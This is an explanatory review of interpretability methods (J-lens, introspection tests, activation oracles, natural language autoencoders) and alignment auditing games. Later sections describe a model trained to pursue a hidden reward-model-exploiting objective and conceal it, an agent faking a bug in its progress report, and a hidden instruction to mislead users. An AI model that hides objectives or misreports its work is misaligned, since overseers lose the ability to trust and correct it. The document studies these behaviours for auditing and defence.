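In an invented two-dimensional example, "spider" is (1, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5.6, 0.8). This activation is 5 × spider + 1 × ant, so c = (5, 1) and σ(c) = (1, 5). The change is −4 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 3.2), and the new activation is (4, 4), or 1 × spider + 5 × ant.

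The swap uses the pseudoinverse because the two vectors overlap. The inner product of the original activation with "ant" is 4, which overstates how strongly "ant" is present, because most of it comes from "spider". In a real model, the activation has thousands of other dimensions, and the swap leaves everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged.

The lens gives mostly meaningless words in the first third of the model's layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92 it lists concepts related to the task, and after that it lists the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the workspace, after the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many separate processes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels and some important differences between the theory and the model's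 workspace.

### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens listed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby". This is unsurprising, because they had defined a J-lens vector by its tendency to make the model say a word.

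The researchers therefore tested concept vectors made without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps across 14 categories, such as countries and animals.

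| What they swapped | Trials with the new concept among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. It fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, which stopped later layers from putting the concept back.

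This result follows partly from the method. Removing the J-space part takes out the directions that on average do most to make the model produce the relevant words, so the remainder was bound to do worse in a test that counts words. The size of the gap is still informative, because a direction's effect in a particular prompt may differ from its average effect.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the vectors simply push the model to say a word. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" vector while it read the message. The model said it detected lightning, and used the word only when it came to name the thought. It named the right concept in most trials.

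Models can also hold a concept in the J-space while writing about something else. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" across a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few. When the model was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens listed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

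The model has weak control over these contents. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it increased this only slightly. When told not to think about the concept, the model still had it in the J-space about as often as when the prompt only mentioned it. Calling the concept irrelevant kept it out more often. Some of what looks like concentration may therefore result from reading the word. The arithmetic example is harder to explain this way, because neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt.

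When the model was told not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the readout on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the instruction itself could bring up these words whether or not the model fails, so the results don't establish that the model notices its own lapse.

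### Swapping the steps of an inference

The evidence is stronger when the swapped concept is an intermediate step rather than the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, and the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 two-step questions, the swap made the new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

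Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs. If the "spider" vector simply contained some "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers also made probes for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each probe into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part explained roughly 10–15% of the variance. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping plain J-lens vectors. Swapping the rest worked in 28% of trials, but this fell to 6% when the researchers kept the J-space amounts fixed.

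The J-lens also picks up planned rhymes and intermediate steps in arithmetic. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space, and it ended the line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" gave "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it. This agrees with the "rabbit" experiment, which used attribution graphs on an older model. When Opus 4.5 was given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers.

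A workspace should also make the same concept available to different operations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this with a swap of "France" for "China", which changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. This is one of the better cases; across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping concepts produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap, so the model may have been using a representation that the lens doesn't capture.

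The weights give some independent support for a shared format. In the workspace layers, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. Ablating those heads cut how often the model reported an implanted concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed the top prediction at 2% of positions.

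This workspace holds little at once. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readout at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the list was all animals, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including some it had not read yet. The lens seems to show the category "animal" as many of its members, so counting the words in a readout overstates the number of separate ideas.

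### What continues without the J-space

Much of what a model does with a piece of information bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the language's name for another in the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

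The readout listed the language about equally often in all these tasks, even those that the swap did not affect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes at least two routes by which the model uses the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts. The test covered only eight passages, but the answers that depended on naming or reasoning about the language followed the swap almost every time.

Line length enters the J-space only when the model is asked about it. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters it has written on the current line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the lens listed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the lens listed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of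 that number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

To test the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to say next, so that they would not just be blocking its answer. Around 25 vectors are typically active, so Anthropic's summary overstates the removal when it describes it as deleting the J-space entirely.

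Ablation affected performance very unevenly across 14 tasks. It barely reduced performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a supplied text. Performance on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest ablation. The ablated model's summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation. Ablation reduced performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps and refer back to them.

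The researchers call the tasks a model can still do without the J-space "automatic", by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought. The label is partly circular, because they also suggest defining automatic processing as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. They have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and some results don't fit the analogy. For example, the model gets much worse at translation without the J-space, though fluent bilinguals often find translating easy.

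The same ablation also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical. The model's descriptions of an imagined person's experience changed in the same way, so the effect applies to language about experience in general.

### Training on reflections the model never writes

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to comment. The effects of ordinary training already gave a hint of this. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the finished assistant's J-space while it was still reading the message, whereas the base model's J-space contained "pain" and "feels" at the same word.

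Gurnee and colleagues tested the prediction with "counterfactual reflection training". They had Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get the reply, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to reflect on the task. They then removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model only on the reflection. The training did not reward better behaviour in the task.

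The researchers evaluated the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to write a progress report from the point where an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. In the other, a system prompt contained a hidden instruction to mislead the user. Scores run from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for outright deception.

| Test | Original model | After training | Original model, ethics vectors ablated | After training, ethics vectors ablated |
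|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-space after training. The last two columns give the scores when the researchers ablated the vectors for these words (176 vectors in the faked-bug test and 63 in the other).

The improvement in honesty is large, but Nanda considers it "not much evidence of the paper's main claims", because several theories of how language models work could have led researchers to try the same training. His objection is fair for the change in behaviour, but the ablation provides more specific evidence. In the faked-bug test, it removed most of the benefit of training and left the original model's score unchanged, as the account predicts. The other test is less clear, because the ablation also made the original model more deceptive.

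### Replication on an open model

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens computed from only 25 prompts. Nanda says that the core claims replicated, but the details are mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing a reported concept | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
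| Intermediate concepts in other languages | Replicated |
| Recognising the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result on two-step questions matters most because these questions provide some of the best evidence in the original study. A model might get from champagne to Paris without first identifying France. It could combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city", and swapping "France" would then work only because it changes Frenchness. Nanda thinks this may be happening in Qwen because the questions were too easy. Nanda doesn't think it is happening in Claude, where swapping the middle step in the relevant layers worked better than swapping the answer. Nanda suggests that the results for rhymes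 and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the replication or a less capable model.

Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but doubts some of the more detailed claims about its structure. In practice, Nanda expects the lens to suggest explanations for odd behaviour, with many false positives, rather than to confirm them. Fitting the lens takes little data and computation. In the original study, a lens fitted on ten prompts beat the other lenses, and Nanda's group fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

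The replication also produced a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). These tokens appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, including "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the group steered against them, the model was less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The finding is preliminary because ablating the tokens had little effect and the group chose the test prompts by hand.

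*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers, and that using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens's known weakness at predicting the next token may explain some of this, but it also did worse on a task where, according to the post, it should have done better. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a comparable workspace.

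A reader commenting on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the forum version of Nanda's review, reports using the lens to detect when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based only on word frequencies in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

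### Gaps in the readout and the J++ lens

Because the lens finds representations through their average effect on the words a model produces, it can miss anything the model uses but is unlikely to put into words. In the line-length experiment, for example, the model was clearly using a count that did not appear in the readout. The lens might also miss a harmful behaviour that had become routine through training. The readout is an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear in it with no indication of how the model relates them.

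The restriction to single tokens is easier to address. The original lens can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" by having Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words, then using the average activation just before each word to derive its direction. Swapping the template direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names could not do this. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer. Another variant uses a model trained to propose whole phrases, which takes much more compute.

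The lens may produce meaningless words in early layers because the model has nothing reportable there or because the lens fails to read it. *R-lens* provides evidence that the lens is at least partly responsible. It changes how the Jacobian is calculated, treating some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed so that errors build up less from layer to layer. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it listed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens did so only at layer 14. Ablating the R-lens directions also damaged the answers more than ablating the J-lens directions in nearly all the models tested. Readout quality did not improve in the smallest models.

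In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described the J++ lens in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every source position equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mainly discard the bad groups. It also adopts the R-lens calculation and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. It is still one linear map per layer, so researchers can substitute it directly for the original, but it shares the original's limitation of describing an activation one token at a time.

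## Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can show how concepts relate, unlike the list of words a lens produces. Researchers can get a sentence about an activation by asking the model itself, by training a second model to answer questions about activations, or by training a second model to write descriptions that a third can use to rebuild the activation. In each case the sentence comes from a language model, which can write fluently even when it has little information.

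### Asking the model

A model's account of its own workings can be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1. Its reports might still sometimes depend on its internal state. To test this, researchers need cases where they know that state. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey created such cases for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding known concepts to a model's activations.

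Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 random words, using the "Tell me about" method that Gurnee and colleagues later used. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added one of the vectors to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model steered towards "bread" will soon write about bread, and could work out from its own text that something is wrong.

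Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

Steering pushes the model towards the word "bread", which explains why it names the concept but doesn't readily explain why it answers "yes". Lindsey tested two simple explanations. One was that the vectors make the model agree with anything, but they didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The other was that the model claims a detection to get a chance to talk about bread, but it still reported an injection in 9 of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The result depends on the prompt, however. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that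 it had noticed the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector before the word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations when it judges whether it meant to say something.

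### What the model detects

Other researchers have since found that open models can detect an injected concept but identify it much less reliably. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control runs (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that correct answers come from the ordinary effect of steering.

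Steering also made Qwen agree with strange claims. At one setting where it detected injections well, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A bias towards "yes" probably explains part of the raw detection rate, but not all of it, because Qwen agreed more often when the question was about an injection into itself. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

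*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these as injections too. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when given a manipulated prompt as a third possible answer. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain this without requiring the model to represent its own states.

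*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) identifies a mechanism of roughly this kind in Gemma 3 27B. Some features soon after the injected layer respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "No". The base model didn't have this circuit, and it claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection as with one. In a different model, whose training checkpoints are public, the ability first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. Ablating Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%, so training the model to deny having thoughts may hide some of what it can detect.

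In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions and asked the model to identify the position. A general sense that something was odd would not be enough to answer correctly. They read the answer from the model's scores for its first token, so the model could not use text it had already written. Three small models averaged between 44% and 66% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Injecting random directions of the same length instead brought accuracy below chance.

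Models can thus report both that there is a disturbance and where it is. But Zou and colleagues used only the concepts that had worked best in a calibration run, and with one set of labels, their Llama model reported a position on 87% of the prompts where they had injected nothing. Asking a model is not yet a very useful way to find out what an ordinary activation means. Even in these experiments, where researchers injected a single strong concept, the models were worst at identifying the concept.

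### Training a model to answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

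h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, so activations from different layers all arrive at a suitable size.

They then train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions in the studied model's system prompt, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations. Training takes only about 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

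The resulting oracles can extract some information that isn't in the text. In one test, the studied models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Karvonen and colleagues say their oracles often guess wrong, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

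The wording of a question can also hint at an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording questions raised or lowered scores by about 10%. For example, "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests an answer, unlike the more open "Why did the assistant answer with this?" When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

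*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports similar trouble with the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released. About half the answers in one sample were too vague to be wrong, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific and false. One answer described a problem about how many eggs two hens had laid, when the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle gave "the number 10" whether the true answer was −8,369 or 2,408.

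Even a correct answer may come only from the surrounding text, which an oracle can reconstruct from the activation because most of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens. Jakkli and colleagues tested this with pairs of problems, one that included a necessary fact and one that left it out. They inserted the same neutral phrase into the model's reasoning on both versions and gave the oracle the activations on that phrase. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs. An oracle may also answer from its own general knowledge, so the conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends always repeating the test with no activation.

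The oracles did better with very weak steering, detecting a push towards pirate talk before another model could find any sign of it in the text.

Some of the poor scores come from how researchers measured performance. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that the original oracle was right only 50% of the time on a yes-or-no task about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because it tended to say "No" to everything. But its preference for "Yes" was stronger when "Yes" was correct. When one random "Yes" case was compared with one random "No" case, the strength of this preference correctly identified the "Yes" case 83% of the time. Measurement can't explain all the poor scores, though, since Jakkli and colleagues had used the same measure on their own sycophancy task and got 60% with the model's full reply.

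Bauer and colleagues improved the training questions and supplied activations from several layers. The new oracles are less vague but still hallucinate often. A simple remedy is to ask each question ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, though only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. The filter helps when errors vary between attempts, but it wouldn't catch an oracle that answers "10" every time.

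### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full contents of an activation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, avoid the need for them. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a piece of English text. The procedure uses three copies of the same language model:

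1. The target model reads a text. The researchers record its activation h at one position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length one.
2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with h in place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in total.
3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only this description. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ of the original.

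Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a deep-layer activation in place of an embedding. The researchers therefore give both copies some initial training. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

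The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. The closer the estimate is to the original activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward. A penalty helps keep the text readable. The reconstructor is trained at the same time by ordinary regression on the descriptions.

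Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The FVE is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

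The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, though. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

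FVE measures only how well another model can use a description, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description's statements are true.

### Evidence that the descriptions mean what they say

The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, in which punctuation, for example, carries the information instead of the text's apparent meaning. This is a real risk, since some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while the FVE went up. To look for such a code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. The FVE would have fallen much further if the information depended on exact wording, so the reconstructor must be using mostly the ordinary meaning.

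The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify something the target model uses. They returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a steering direction:

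Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

When they added this direction at the line break with enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". About half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd or incoherent. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. Haiku 3.5 did change its rhyme in a similar test, at the layer where the earlier rhyme study had located the plan.

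Since the edited text contained "mouse", the steering may just have made the model more likely to say that word. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers more often, and worked better than steering in a random direction. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it must have changed something the model uses to choose one. But this set-up is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

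### Confabulation

The descriptions contain many false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a cautionary example from the carrot couplet, where one description wrongly stated that the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims to trust by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the text. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur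 in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read for themes and give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs.

These rules come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Researchers most want to use claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked against the text. Applying the rules to those claims is an extrapolation, though they may hold there too.

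False claims shouldn't help the reconstructor rebuild the activation, and deleting one did increase the error less, on average, than deleting a true one. But the differences were too noisy to judge single claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could match descriptions to the activations they came from. On 40 conversations, the model chose the right description over those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The researchers then made one claim in each description false. The altered descriptions still identified their own activation 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals. A description can therefore contain plenty of information about an activation and still be wrong about something important.

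*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a true description may also identify a state without explaining what the state does. The reconstructor is most of a language model, so if the verbalizer copied the whole input, the reconstructor could process it much as the target model did and arrive at a similar activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the NLA can't copy the whole input, because they train it on activations from texts longer than a description can be. But descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word.

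### Does the describer add its own inferences?

The most serious worry is that the verbalizer, which is itself a capable language model, may draw conclusions that the target model never drew. For example, if an activation encodes only that an email describes an affair and an imminent shutdown, the verbalizer could infer that this looks like a safety test and write that the target model suspects one. The description would be plausible, and an auditor would wrongly believe that the target model had made this inference. A linear probe can mislead in other ways, but it can't make inferences of this kind.

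Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen. Their main answer, which they present as speculation, is that the verbalizer sees only one activation, so it has less to reason from than a model asked to comment on the whole transcript. They add that nobody asks the verbalizer leading questions. An unprompted description of the user as a native Russian speaker is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the user is one. The descriptions also largely agree with SAE features from the same activations, although the features are usually broader.

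The point about leading questions is good, but it applies less well to the warm start, because the summaries came from a model that the researchers had asked to imagine what another model "must be 'thinking about'". The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Even if the verbalizer receives only one activation, its output could still be an inference from what that activation contains.

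Training on reconstruction does little to prevent this. If the verbalizer writes "suspects a test" whenever an activation encodes an affair and a shutdown, the reconstructor can learn to turn that phrase back into an affair and a shutdown. The error stays low even though the verbalizer added the idea of a test. Only evidence from outside the NLA can expose this, so the researchers use descriptions to suggest hypotheses and then test them with other methods. The experiment with odd and even numbers is an example of such a test, because its result depended on the target model's behaviour.

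The computation that NLAs require limits how widely they can be used. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extend NLAs to use several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false claims. They also test whether NLAs reveal knowledge that a model withheld, a misleading hint that it followed, or something it made up without saying so. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but longer training lowered the scores on some of the auditing tests.

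## Tests where the hidden answer is known

Nobody can observe a model's true reasons for what it does, so researchers usually have no known answer against which to check a feature label or a description of an activation. One solution is a "model organism", a model they have trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, one group plants the flaw and trains the model to hide it, and auditors then try to find it. If auditors with a certain tool succeed more often than auditors without it, the tool helps to find at least that flaw.

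### The hidden-objective game

In the best-known game, from 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret objective. Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, which scores replies in place of human raters and sometimes gives high scores to the wrong things. The variant's objective was to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly.

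Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the target's training, which began with text that included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly catalogued 52 biases shared by all reward models, some harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and some harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the objective behind all the biased behavior, so noticing chocolate in an omelette recipe isn't enough.

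*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people played the game without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the tools that led to the answer. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success in the early versions of the game depended on access to the target's training data. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline in the game. He took this mainly as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought. The three wins are good evidence that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but weaker evidence that doing so requires looking at activations.

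### Agents as auditors

Four teams are too few to separate a tool's value from its users' skill, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won the same game in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

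The researchers also built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to read the many transcripts it flagged. The researchers had used the hidden-objective game while developing the first agent, so its win rate may be inflated. Agents sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation.

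The agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but not with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating text. An auditor can win that way without learning what makes the target add chocolate.

### The 2026 rerun

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text, without the invented documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game.

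Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one did so less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions identifying the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help under any conditions. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. Agents with an NLA didn't recover significantly more of the individual habits, and the NLA mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause.

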